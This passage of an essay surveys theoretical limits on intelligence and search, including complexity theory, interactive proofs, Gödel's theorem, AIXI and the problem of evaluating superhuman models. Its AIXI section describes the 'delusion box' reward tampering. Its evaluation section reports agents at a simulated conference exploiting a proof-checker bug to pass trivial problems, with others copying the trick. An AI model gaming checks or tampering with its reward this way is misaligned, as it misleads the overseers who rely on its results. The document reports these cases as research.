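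The theorem averages over every conceivable problem, and nearly all of these are noise. This makes it a weak basis for arguing, as people sometimes do, that a superintelligence is impossible because no mind could be better than others at everything. With a thousand substances there are 2^1000 possible problems. Fewer than one in a thousand of these can be summarized in a way that saves more than ten bits over listing every result. In almost all of them, what a chemist learns about one molecule gives no clue about the next, so the chemist would do just as well choosing at random.

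In the real world, though, similar molecules often have similar effects, which is why changing a known drug one group at a time works as often as it does. On problems with this kind of structure, one order of search can be far better than another. The theorem still rules out an order that is best for all possible problems, so any searcher's advantage has to come from how well its prior matches the problems it faces.

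Human priors came from evolution and a few thousand years of culture. There is little reason to expect them to be the best possible priors for protein design or algebraic geometry, which played no part in the lives of early humans. A machine that learned its prior from millions of proteins might well do better at protein design. This is a reason to expect room for improvement, but it doesn't show how much.

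### The gap between finding and checking

Suppose a host must choose party guests under conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". Each condition mentions three people, and all the conditions must hold. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. With 100 possible guests there are 2^100 guest lists, or about 10^30. Finding one that meets every condition may take a very long time, but checking a proposed list only requires reading through the conditions once.

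The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

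Problems that look hard sometimes turn out to be easy. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Computer scientists had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, but no one proved it was in P until three of them at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur did so in 2002.

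If P equals NP, people could find in polynomial time any answer they can check quickly, including mathematical proofs of reasonable length. Levin's search is a known way to do this. Some fixed program would find the answers quickly, and searching for that program would only multiply the time by a constant, though the constant might be extremely large. If P does not equal NP, some problems in NP have no fast method of solution, whether a person or an AI is trying to solve them.

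Nobody has settled whether P ≠ NP, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, November 2026) still treats it as an assumption. But AI has recently proved a closely related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs on 23 November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Leslie Valiant made the conjecture in 1979, and it is about formulas built from addition and multiplication. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently, and the conjecture implies that they can't do the same for the permanent.

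These results don't prove P ≠ NP. Root.cz reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof may not be far off. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford also thinks the results may bring a proof closer, but that it will probably need new approaches.

OpenAI has also proved exactly how fast the multiplication of square matrices can get in the standard model of arithmetic. The work grows as n^2.25, where n is the width of the matrices, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8. Even a superintelligence couldn't find a method in this model whose work grows more slowly.

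### A limit that turned out to be false

The P versus NP question leaves open how much time hard problems must take to solve. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that, for some constant ε above zero, no method can solve 3-SAT with n variables (here, guests) in time proportional to 2^(εn). Roughly, each extra guest should multiply the time by at least some fixed factor. Hundreds of studies relied on ETH. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) quotes Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic who felt vindicated when it was disproved.

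It fell in October 2026. One of OpenAI's models found a disproof on 16 October and OpenAI announced it ten days later, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic announced its own disproof on the same day. Both consist of methods that count the solutions of a 3-SAT problem in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute ETH. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would still be 66 per cent of n for 2^100 guests and 13 per cent of n for 2^10,000.

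That is far from polynomial time, so P versus NP is unaffected. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), where n is raised to a power below 1. The new methods don't contradict this hypothesis, and most of the limits researchers had derived from ETH still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

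The methods also don't help anyone with an actual problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem has to be before Anthropic's method beats the best earlier ones. For an easy kind of problem, with as many conditions as guests, the required size was about 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin's improvements reduced it to about 2^420, but the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Better constants won't fix this, because by Majdoddin's calculation no method with the same basic design can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 guests.

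Most experts accepted a limit on search for a quarter of a century before it was shown to be false, so other unproved limits may be false too. But the improvement that disproves a limit can be too small to make search faster in practice.

### How a weak checker can test a strong searcher

A checker can't verify some claims just by reading a short answer. Suppose someone claims that exactly 3,127 guest lists satisfy the host's conditions. Showing those lists wouldn't prove that all the others fail.

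Interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in 1985, get round this with random questions. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who couldn't see a difference would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

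Counting guest lists works in a similar way, but with algebra. Take just two guests, X and Y, at least one of whom must come. Write 1 for coming and 0 for staying away. The formula g(x, y) = x + y − xy then gives 1 for an acceptable list and 0 for an unacceptable one, so adding up its value over all four lists gives the number of acceptable lists, which is 3. A powerful prover can convince a weak checker of this as follows:

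1. The prover sends p(x) = x + 1, which is meant to be g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The checker confirms that p(0) + p(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 5. Since p(5) = 6, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends q(y) = 5 − 4y, which is meant to be g(5, y). The checker confirms that q(0) + q(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 7, and works out g(5, 7) directly. It is −23, and so is q(7), so the checker accepts.

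If the prover had claimed that there were 4 acceptable lists, the correct formula, x + 1, would have failed the first test. A false formula such as 2x + 1 passes it, because 1 + 3 = 4. But the lines 2x + 1 and x + 1 cross only at 0, so for almost any random number the prover must defend another false claim. At 5, it has to defend 11 when the correct value is 6. The false claims nearly always continue until the last step, where the checker does the calculation itself and catches the error. Real versions use remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers manageable. With 100 guests, the checker needs only 100 rounds, while a direct count would go through 2^100 lists.

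In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this to every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include the question of who can force a win in many board games, on boards of any size, if the number of moves is limited. A person with a laptop could in principle become almost certain that White can force a win, even if they could not find the winning moves themselves. Humans could therefore check some of the work of a machine vastly better than they are at finding things.

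This only works for claims that somebody has stated exactly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids. Lean had verified the formal proof, but Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that it didn't match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. Still, a proof checker confirms only what is in the code, and people have to check that the code expresses the claim they care about.

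Verification doesn't bring understanding either. After verifying, the colour-blind person still doesn't know what red looks like. Impagliazzo told The Standard that when people solve a problem, they also share the thinking that led to the solution, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution. He expects that, at least until next year's models arrive, AI will take over much of the solving and leave people to verify and explain.

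### Choosing the best of many ideas

Most ideas don't come with an exact test, and someone has to judge them with some error. Suppose a generator produces n independent candidates and a judge scores them all and picks the one with the highest score. If quality and scores follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation r, there is a simple formula for how good the pick will be. A candidate that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality of r × s standard deviations above average. So

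expected quality of the pick = r × M(n),

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. An r of 1 describes a perfect judge, and an r of 0 describes one who might as well toss a coin.

| Candidates | M(n) | Pick with r = 0.3 | Pick with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

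M(n) grows very slowly, roughly like the square root of the logarithm of n. A judge with r = 0.6 who chooses among 100 candidates gets an expected quality of 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5. To match that, a judge who is half as accurate (r = 0.3) needs M(n) to be 5.0, which takes about two million candidates, or 20,000 times as many.

The weaker judge has a cheaper option, which is to ask for more opinions. If k judges each have correlation r with quality and make independent errors, the average of their scores has correlation

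R = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k).

Six judges with r = 0.3 reach about 0.61 together. They need only 600 judgements on 100 candidates, where one of them alone would need two million to do as well. But this works only if their errors are independent. Six copies of the same AI would mostly repeat one another's mistakes, and six chemists who had never thought of checking kidneys would all miss the same problem. A larger committee might therefore make up for people judging less precisely than an AI, but it couldn't make up for a criterion that the AI has and people lack.

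The formula's result also depends on assuming a bell curve. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, as may be true in science, extra candidates help more than the formula suggests. They can help much less if the judge occasionally makes a wild error, because a search through two million candidates is very likely to pick ones the judge has overrated. Even under the formula, the winner of that search scores 5 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality is only 1.5 standard deviations above average.

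### Hard problems in practice

P versus NP and ETH are about the worst case, meaning the hardest problem of each size. Critics of arguments from these limits object that people rarely need to solve the worst case or find a perfect solution. Deutsch uses a standard example of a hard problem, finding the shortest route through many cities. Yet by 2006 researchers had found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Ordinary methods usually get within a few per cent of the best route, and programs for 3-SAT and similar problems routinely handle industrial problems with millions of variables.

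Protein folding shows how misleading worst-case difficulty can be. In 2021 MIT Technology Review listed it among the problems that would become more tractable if P equalled NP. By then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could already predict the shapes of many proteins accurately because it had learned patterns from known structures, without needing a fast method for every conceivable chain of amino acids.

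Finding an approximate answer can also be hard. Random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions in a 3-SAT problem on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a larger share, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once. Brunner and colleagues also show that, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, getting within some fixed margin of the best answer takes nearly as long as finding it. But these are also worst-case results, so the same objection applies.

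It is weaker for problems where a nearly correct answer is useless. A delivery route that is 2 per cent too long is still useful, but a proof with one false step may prove nothing, and a key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the message. Encryption designers look for problems that are hard almost every time. Nobody designs theorems to be hard, and people regularly find proofs even though the search can be hopeless in the worst case.

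## Whether new criteria for judging ideas can be added without limit

Every search needs a criterion, and people can judge criteria as well as ideas. The chemist first judged drugs only by how far they lowered blood pressure and later added a check for kidney damage. The chemist could defend the change as better for patients' health. But health is a criterion too, and someone could ask why it is the right one.

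Ancient Greek sceptics noticed that a chain of reasons like this must go on forever, go round in a circle, or stop at something that has no further reason behind it. If it stops at one fixed criterion, all good criteria follow from that one, and minds differ only in how well they apply it. If minds can keep adding criteria that don't follow from the ones they had, one mind might eventually judge ideas by criteria that another has never thought of.

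### Adding axioms to arithmetic

Mathematics has an unusually exact criterion. A statement counts as established if someone can prove it from accepted axioms, and a computer can check the proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no such criterion covers every truth about whole numbers. If a program can list the axioms, and they include basic arithmetic and don't lead to a contradiction, some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from them.

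Mathematicians call the standard axioms for whole numbers Peano arithmetic, or PA. Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that a claim about proofs becomes a claim about numbers. He could then write an arithmetical statement, G, that is true exactly when G has no proof in PA. A first strengthening of PA goes like this:

1. Suppose PA had a proof of G. The proof would have a code number, and a routine calculation in PA would confirm that this number codes a proof of G. PA would then contain proofs of both G and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent.
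2. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof in PA, and G is therefore true.
3. This reasoning uses only arithmetic, so PA has a proof of "if PA is consistent, then G".
4. Add "PA is consistent" as a new axiom, and call the result PA₁. G now follows immediately.
5. Gödel's theorem applies to PA₁ too, so PA₁ has an unprovable truth of its own. Adding "PA₁ is consistent" gives PA₂, and so on.

G is an artificial statement, but some natural ones can't be proved in PA either. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the number of steps needed to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every starting number eventually leads to 0. His proof used infinite numbers,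 and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA alone can't prove the result.

In 1939 Turing published a study of how far such strengthening could go. Stage ω pools the axioms of PA₁, PA₂ and all the other numbered stages, and stage ω + 1 adds the statement that the axioms of stage ω are consistent. Writing that statement requires a program that lists the axioms of stage ω, and many different programs do. Turing showed that for any true statement of the form "no number fails this test", one of these programs makes the statement provable at stage ω + 1. However, that program is designed to list the proper axioms as long as no number fails the test, and to go wrong if one does. To be sure that it lists the proper axioms, one must already know that no number fails.

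In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger new axiom at each stage. The axiom states, roughly, that a general claim is true if every individual case of it is provable. He showed that every truth of arithmetic then has a proof along a suitable route through the stages. But no program can find such a route, because it could then list all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

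Emil Post connected these limits with creativity in 1944. In a numbered list of all programs, a stopper is a program that eventually stops when given its own number. Suppose program 57 stops only when given the number of a non-stopper. If it stopped when given 57, it would be a stopper, which contradicts that rule. So it never stops on 57, which makes it a non-stopper that it fails to identify. Post called sets like the stoppers "creative" because a fixed recipe can improve on any program that correctly identifies some of the numbers outside the set. He concluded that mathematical thinking must remain essentially creative. But a machine can follow this recipe as easily as a person can, since it only involves adding the program's own number to those it identifies.

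These theorems show that no fixed list of axioms is enough even for the fixed aim of finding truths about whole numbers, but they don't show that the aim ever has to change.

### Criticising a standard

Karl Popper, whose philosophy Deutsch builds on, thought that people don't need to justify their ideas from the ground up. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) summarises his view that knowledge grows when people guess at theories and then try to refute them with tests and arguments. One black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it or, in Popper's view, even make it more probable.

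Popper later applied this to standards too. People can use an unproven standard until someone finds a problem with it. They find the problem using other standards, which they can examine later. The regress is then harmless, because nobody has to finish it before starting work.

Physicists have sometimes dropped a standard for judging theories because a successful theory failed to meet it. In the seventeenth century, many of them held that bodies could affect each other only by contact. Leibniz objected to Newton's theory of gravity because it said the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space. But the theory predicted the motions of the planets so well that most physicists gave up the contact requirement.

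One could reply that physicists dropped a minor standard because it got in the way of a major one, successful prediction, which never changed. Popper and Deutsch don't accept prediction as the final standard. They want theories to explain why things happen, so they may prefer one of two theories that make the same predictions. Still, being able to criticise any standard doesn't guarantee that people will find a better one. They could switch back and forth between the same two standards forever.

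Velthoven and Marcus argue that current AI can't advance science by itself, because it adjusts probabilities to fit data and can't explain why one theory is preferable to another. Their argument is about how engineers train models, but a model might learn to criticise theories while learning to predict what people write. AI has since proved important conjectures, including one that Genewein and colleagues mention, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. But mathematicians already had an exact standard for judging those proofs, so the proofs are weak evidence about whether AI can improve a standard.

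### Searching for novelty

The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley has a practical objection to fixed goals. As Budd and Scarfe (2026) describe it in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, he argues that ambitious goals are deceptive because the steps that lead to them often seem unrelated to them. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site, and someone who wants to be a billionaire will almost certainly fail if they take an ordinary job and keep maximising their salary. Stanley therefore recommends giving up objectives and searching for novelty. The chemist who stopped at B might have benefited from this advice, since they could only have reached the best pill by first moving to a worse one.

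Stanley and Joel Lehman tested the idea on simulated robots in a 2011 study. When they bred control programs for getting close to the exit of a hard maze full of dead ends, only 3 of 40 runs solved it, compared with 39 of 40 when they bred programs for ending up somewhere new. This is strong evidence that the obvious criterion can be a poor guide. But novelty is also a criterion, and it stayed the same throughout. Lehman and Stanley still needed the exit to decide which runs had succeeded.

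Most new things are worthless, so a search for novelty needs some way to exclude noise. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that does this. Let ℓ(t, T) be an observer's expected error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. A system is open-ended for that observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable:

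- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose the items are lessons in an endless course, and a student who has taken t lessons predicts lesson T with an error of T − t. After 3 lessons, the error is 7 for lesson 10 and 17 for lesson 20. Because the course never ends, there is always a less predictable lesson ahead. After 9 lessons, the error for lesson 10 has fallen to 1, so the earlier lessons helped the student predict it.

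A television that shows random noise isn't open-ended, because once the viewer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, because the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. New aircraft designs can be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien who already knows everything about aircraft.

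Hughes and colleagues argue that any superintelligence must be open-ended for humans, because it has to keep discovering solutions that no human has found. In 2024 they thought language models were not open-ended, because developers trained them on fixed collections of data, and an observer who could model the whole collection would eventually stop being surprised. Developers now also train models through trial and error on generated tasks, so the objection is weaker. But this kind of training can also stop producing surprising new abilities, as it did after about a month with Google DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks.

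Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness doesn't require anyone to adopt new criteria. The measure of error represents what the observer finds interesting, and the observer has to fix it without knowing anything about the system. A system could therefore surprise an observer forever while the observer judged it by the same standard. A system can also keep adding standards without being open-ended. In the series PA₁, PA₂, PA₃, each new axiom states that the previous system is consistent, and once an observer has noticed this pattern, the next axiom is no surprise.

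### One rule for every task

On the theory of universal AI, a single fixed rule is enough for every task that a computer could simulate. In each round, an agent acts and its environment sends back an observation and a reward. The environment could be a game, a market or a chemistry laboratory. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

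The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An agent is therefore intelligent to the extent that it does well everywhere, with simple environments counting for more. Suppose there were only three environments, with made-up lengths of 3, 5 and 20 bits:

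| Agent | Always go left (3 bits) | Alternate left and right (5 bits) | Chess (20 bits) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Learner that remembers its last move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, has the highest possible score. At each step it chooses the policy π with the largest value of

Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ),

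where w(μ) is proportional to 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that environment μ would have produced everything seen so far, and V now counts only future reward. In other words, AIXI considers every computable explanation of its experience, trusts the simple ones that fit, and acts to get as much reward as it can expect.

Suppose it takes 5 bits to describe a fair coin and 10 bits to describe one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. AIXI starts by rating the fair coin as 32 times more likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so after six heads in a row AIXI rates the biased coin as slightly more likely, using the same criterion throughout.

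AIXI could acquire the chemist's kidney check in the same way. If its reward depended on patients' health, AIXI would learn that kidney damage lowers the reward and would start to avoid drugs that cause such damage. An agent like this could develop any number of working standards to serve one final criterion. So even a mind with only eight modes of intelligence might never run out of new standards.

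AIXI is optimal only in a limited sense. Genewein and colleagues explain that it doesn't get the most reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward when simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter also based their measure of intelligence on AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is partly a result of how they defined the measure.

### What the rule leaves open

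Nobody can follow AIXI's rule exactly, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. People can build approximations that improve with more computing power, but for any learner a computer can run, there is a world where its predictions are always wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963. The world shows a 0 whenever the learner predicts a 1, and a 1 whenever it predicts a 0. A computer can simulate this world, so another program could predict it correctly every time. A better learner is therefore always possible, just as every list of axioms leaves something unproved.

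AIXI's rule also depends on the programming language, or reference machine, used to measure simplicity. The choice hardly matters for measuring the complexity of a long text, because a translator between two languages adds a fixed number of bits. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Suppose the language has very short descriptions for worlds in which any break from routine ends all reward forever. An AIXI that earns a moderate reward from its routine won't risk a change, so it never finds out that the danger wasn't real. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains more generally that a bad choice can keep AIXI following almost any policy that earns enough reward, even when a better one exists.

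Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter measure is "entirely subjective". When Hutter and Legg proposed it eight years earlier, they expected the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent machines. Allowing only languages that are easy to translate into a standard one could rule out strange languages, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the standard language, which brings back the regress that the fixed rule was supposed to end.

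AIXI's reward also comes from outside. If a hospital rewards it only for lower blood pressure, it will take kidneys into account only so far as they affect blood pressure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory from rewards to a wide class of utility functions, which score how well things have gone. This allows many more goals, but someone still has to choose one.

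An external reward also gives the agent a reason to cheat. Genewein and colleagues discuss the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs so that it always appears to receive the maximum reward. They suggest that an agent rewarded for gaining knowledge would lose interest in the box once it understood how the box worked. Such an agent would follow a fixed rule and still keep looking for new things to learn, much as Stanley wants, so a fixed criterion and open-ended discovery are partly compatible.

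### Whether humans can see truths that machines cannot

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. Suppose a program could prove everything that a mathematician can prove. If the program is consistent, Gödel's method produces a statement G that it can't prove. But the mathematician can see that G is true, so the program can't prove everything the mathematician can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further in two books published in 1989 and 1994.

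Most logicians reject this argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the program is consistent, G is true, and the program can prove that too, as in step 3 above. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the program is consistent. Putnam objected in 1960 that a person may have no way to tell whether a complicated program is consistent. Even experts misjudge short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him in a letter that it contained a contradiction.

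Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that mathematicians might also be machines without knowing which machines they are. They could not then write down their own G. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem puts no limit on what an inconsistent system can prove. C. H. Whiteley illustrated the problem in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make their minds more powerful than his.

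Penrose replied that individual mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that mathematicians as a community can know that their methods are sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that assuming they can know this leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not mathematicians are machines. Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that humans can never solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he didn't claim that his theorem proved it.

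Penrose also suspects that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. Much as Deutsch does, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that known physics doesn't support this. Even a machine that threw entangled particles into a black hole and decoded the radiation could compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. If Penrose turned out to be right, brains would surpass ordinary computers but not necessarily all machines, because engineers might be able to build machines that use the new physics.

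### Choosing the right extension

These arguments do not show that humans or machines have an ability that the other must lack. Both can add the axiom that their current axioms are consistent, and both can criticise a standard and try another. If human thinking is computable, Feferman's theorem means that neither has a method that always picks the right extension.

Mathematicians already face such choices. Georg Cantor conjectured in 1878 that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove this. Some proposed new axioms make the conjecture true and others make it false. Set theorists can reject an axiom that leads to a contradiction, but the lack of a contradiction doesn't show that an axiom is right, so they also compare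 axioms by how natural they seem and how much they explain.

Such choices depend on judgement, so a machine could be much better at them than people, though the difference would be one of skill and not of kind. People might find it hard to confirm that the machine was better, because they could check its proofs but would have no comparable test for its axioms.

Machines might instead be worse than humans. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, one of their co-authors, that AI trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form basic new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. But no human of that period could have done it either. Physicists took more than two centuries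 to get from Newton to Einstein, with the help of new instruments and experiments. A fair test would have to give the model those as well.

### When human tests stop measuring

Developers face a practical version of the regress whenever they test a model. Genewein and colleagues call it the evaluation problem. Human experts write most benchmarks and decide which answers are correct. If two models get every answer right, the test can't show which is better, even if one of them could solve far harder problems. Even difficult tests, such as the advanced mathematics problems in FrontierMath, are rapidly becoming too easy for models. Once models outperform the experts, comparing their work with human solutions is no longer informative.

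The lack of a good test could also hold back AI development. A system that improves itself needs a test that identifies which changes are improvements, and an imprecise test can reward the wrong ones. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents protested, tried to alert the organisers, and finally staged a boycott. The agents who cheated satisfied the checker without doing what the experimenters intended.

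Some tests are not limited by human ability. Systems can compete against one another, as chess programs do, or set one another problems. They can also compete to compress large amounts of data, which rewards them for finding patterns whether or not humans have noticed them. Each of these tests measures a real ability, but a system that beats all its rivals at chess may be no better than them at medicine, and nobody knows how to combine the tests into a practical measure of general intelligence.

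People may also fail to recognise what they are looking at. Hutter notes that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a society of increasingly intelligent machines might look more and more like noise from outside. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, it would stop being learnable for humans and so would no longer be open-ended for them. Machines could prevent this by unpacking and explaining their results. No one has proved in general that people can't determine whether a machine is intelligent. Fox finds that Rice's theorem, a result about which properties of programs another program can detect, doesn't settle the question, though some researchers had used it to argue for such limits.

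Developers could also judge a system by whether it makes progress on a broad goal such as science. They would not need an answer key, and the system could succeed in ways they had not thought of. But clear successes are rare and can take years to confirm, so developers would learn slowly whether one version was better than the last.

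## Experiments on whether AI systems produce new ideas

The abstraction barrier is Lerchner's hypothesis that AI can recombine human concepts but can't form basic new ones. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to it, though few were designed to test it.

According to Genewein and colleagues, Lerchner thinks that computation only manipulates symbols, and that only an agent with experience of the world can connect those symbols to physical reality. People formed the concept of force by pushing things and testing their guesses over many centuries. A language model, which learns by predicting text, gets the concept ready-made from what they wrote. *Language and Thought* (2025) makes much the same point about where models get their abstractions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites an estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour puts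 out only about 10. Text therefore leaves out nearly all the detail that people take in, and a model that learns from text copies their summary of the world.

But a summary can contain what is needed to build new concepts. Geometers worked out how to describe curved spaces of any dimension from older ideas about lengths and angles, without experiencing such spaces. The barrier exists only if some important concepts can't be built this way. It also may not apply to systems that learn from raw measurements or by acting. Genewein and colleagues think AI may need that kind of training to get past the barrier, in which case new concepts could arrive only as fast as experiments can test them. They add that a large group of AIs might still outperform human experts even if each member had only human concepts.

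### Models that know only the past

One way to test whether AI can produce new ideas is to train a model on old text and see whether it arrives at a later idea. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving a system only what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." This test is fairer than one that starts with what people knew before Newton, because at least one human has derived the theory from what was known in 1911.

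Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack the kind of abduction the test requires. Abduction means coming up with a cause for something surprising. Zahavy accepts that models are good at induction, which finds patterns in data, and are rapidly getting good at deduction, which works out what a set of assumptions implies. He also accepts that they can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but he doesn't think they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

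According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, his reason is that models learn by reducing their prediction errors, and Newton's physics made almost none. The known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet, Vulcan. A system that only reduced errors would also have added a planet.

Einstein had a reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity that didn't depend on new data. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly, but special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A system that looked for contradictions between accepted theories could have found this one from published work alone.

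A 1911 cutoff is also too late to test whether a model could come up with Einstein's main assumption, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable to someone inside a small closed laboratory. Einstein published it in 1907, so it could be in the model's training text. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, so passing would mostly show that the model could carry out a very long derivation. To test whether it could come up with the assumption itself, the training text would have to stop in 1906.

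*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompting a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Researchers therefore have to train new models from scratch for such a test, and several have done so.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and descriptions of experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it didn't develop the suggestion, and most of its answers imitated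 the style of old physics without making sense of the evidence.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on modern web pages. They also tested whether models trained only on text from before digital computers could learn to write computer programs. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models trained on web pages, and all their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best of these, a model saw a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of how to reverse a procedure, but people in 1930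 already had that concept.

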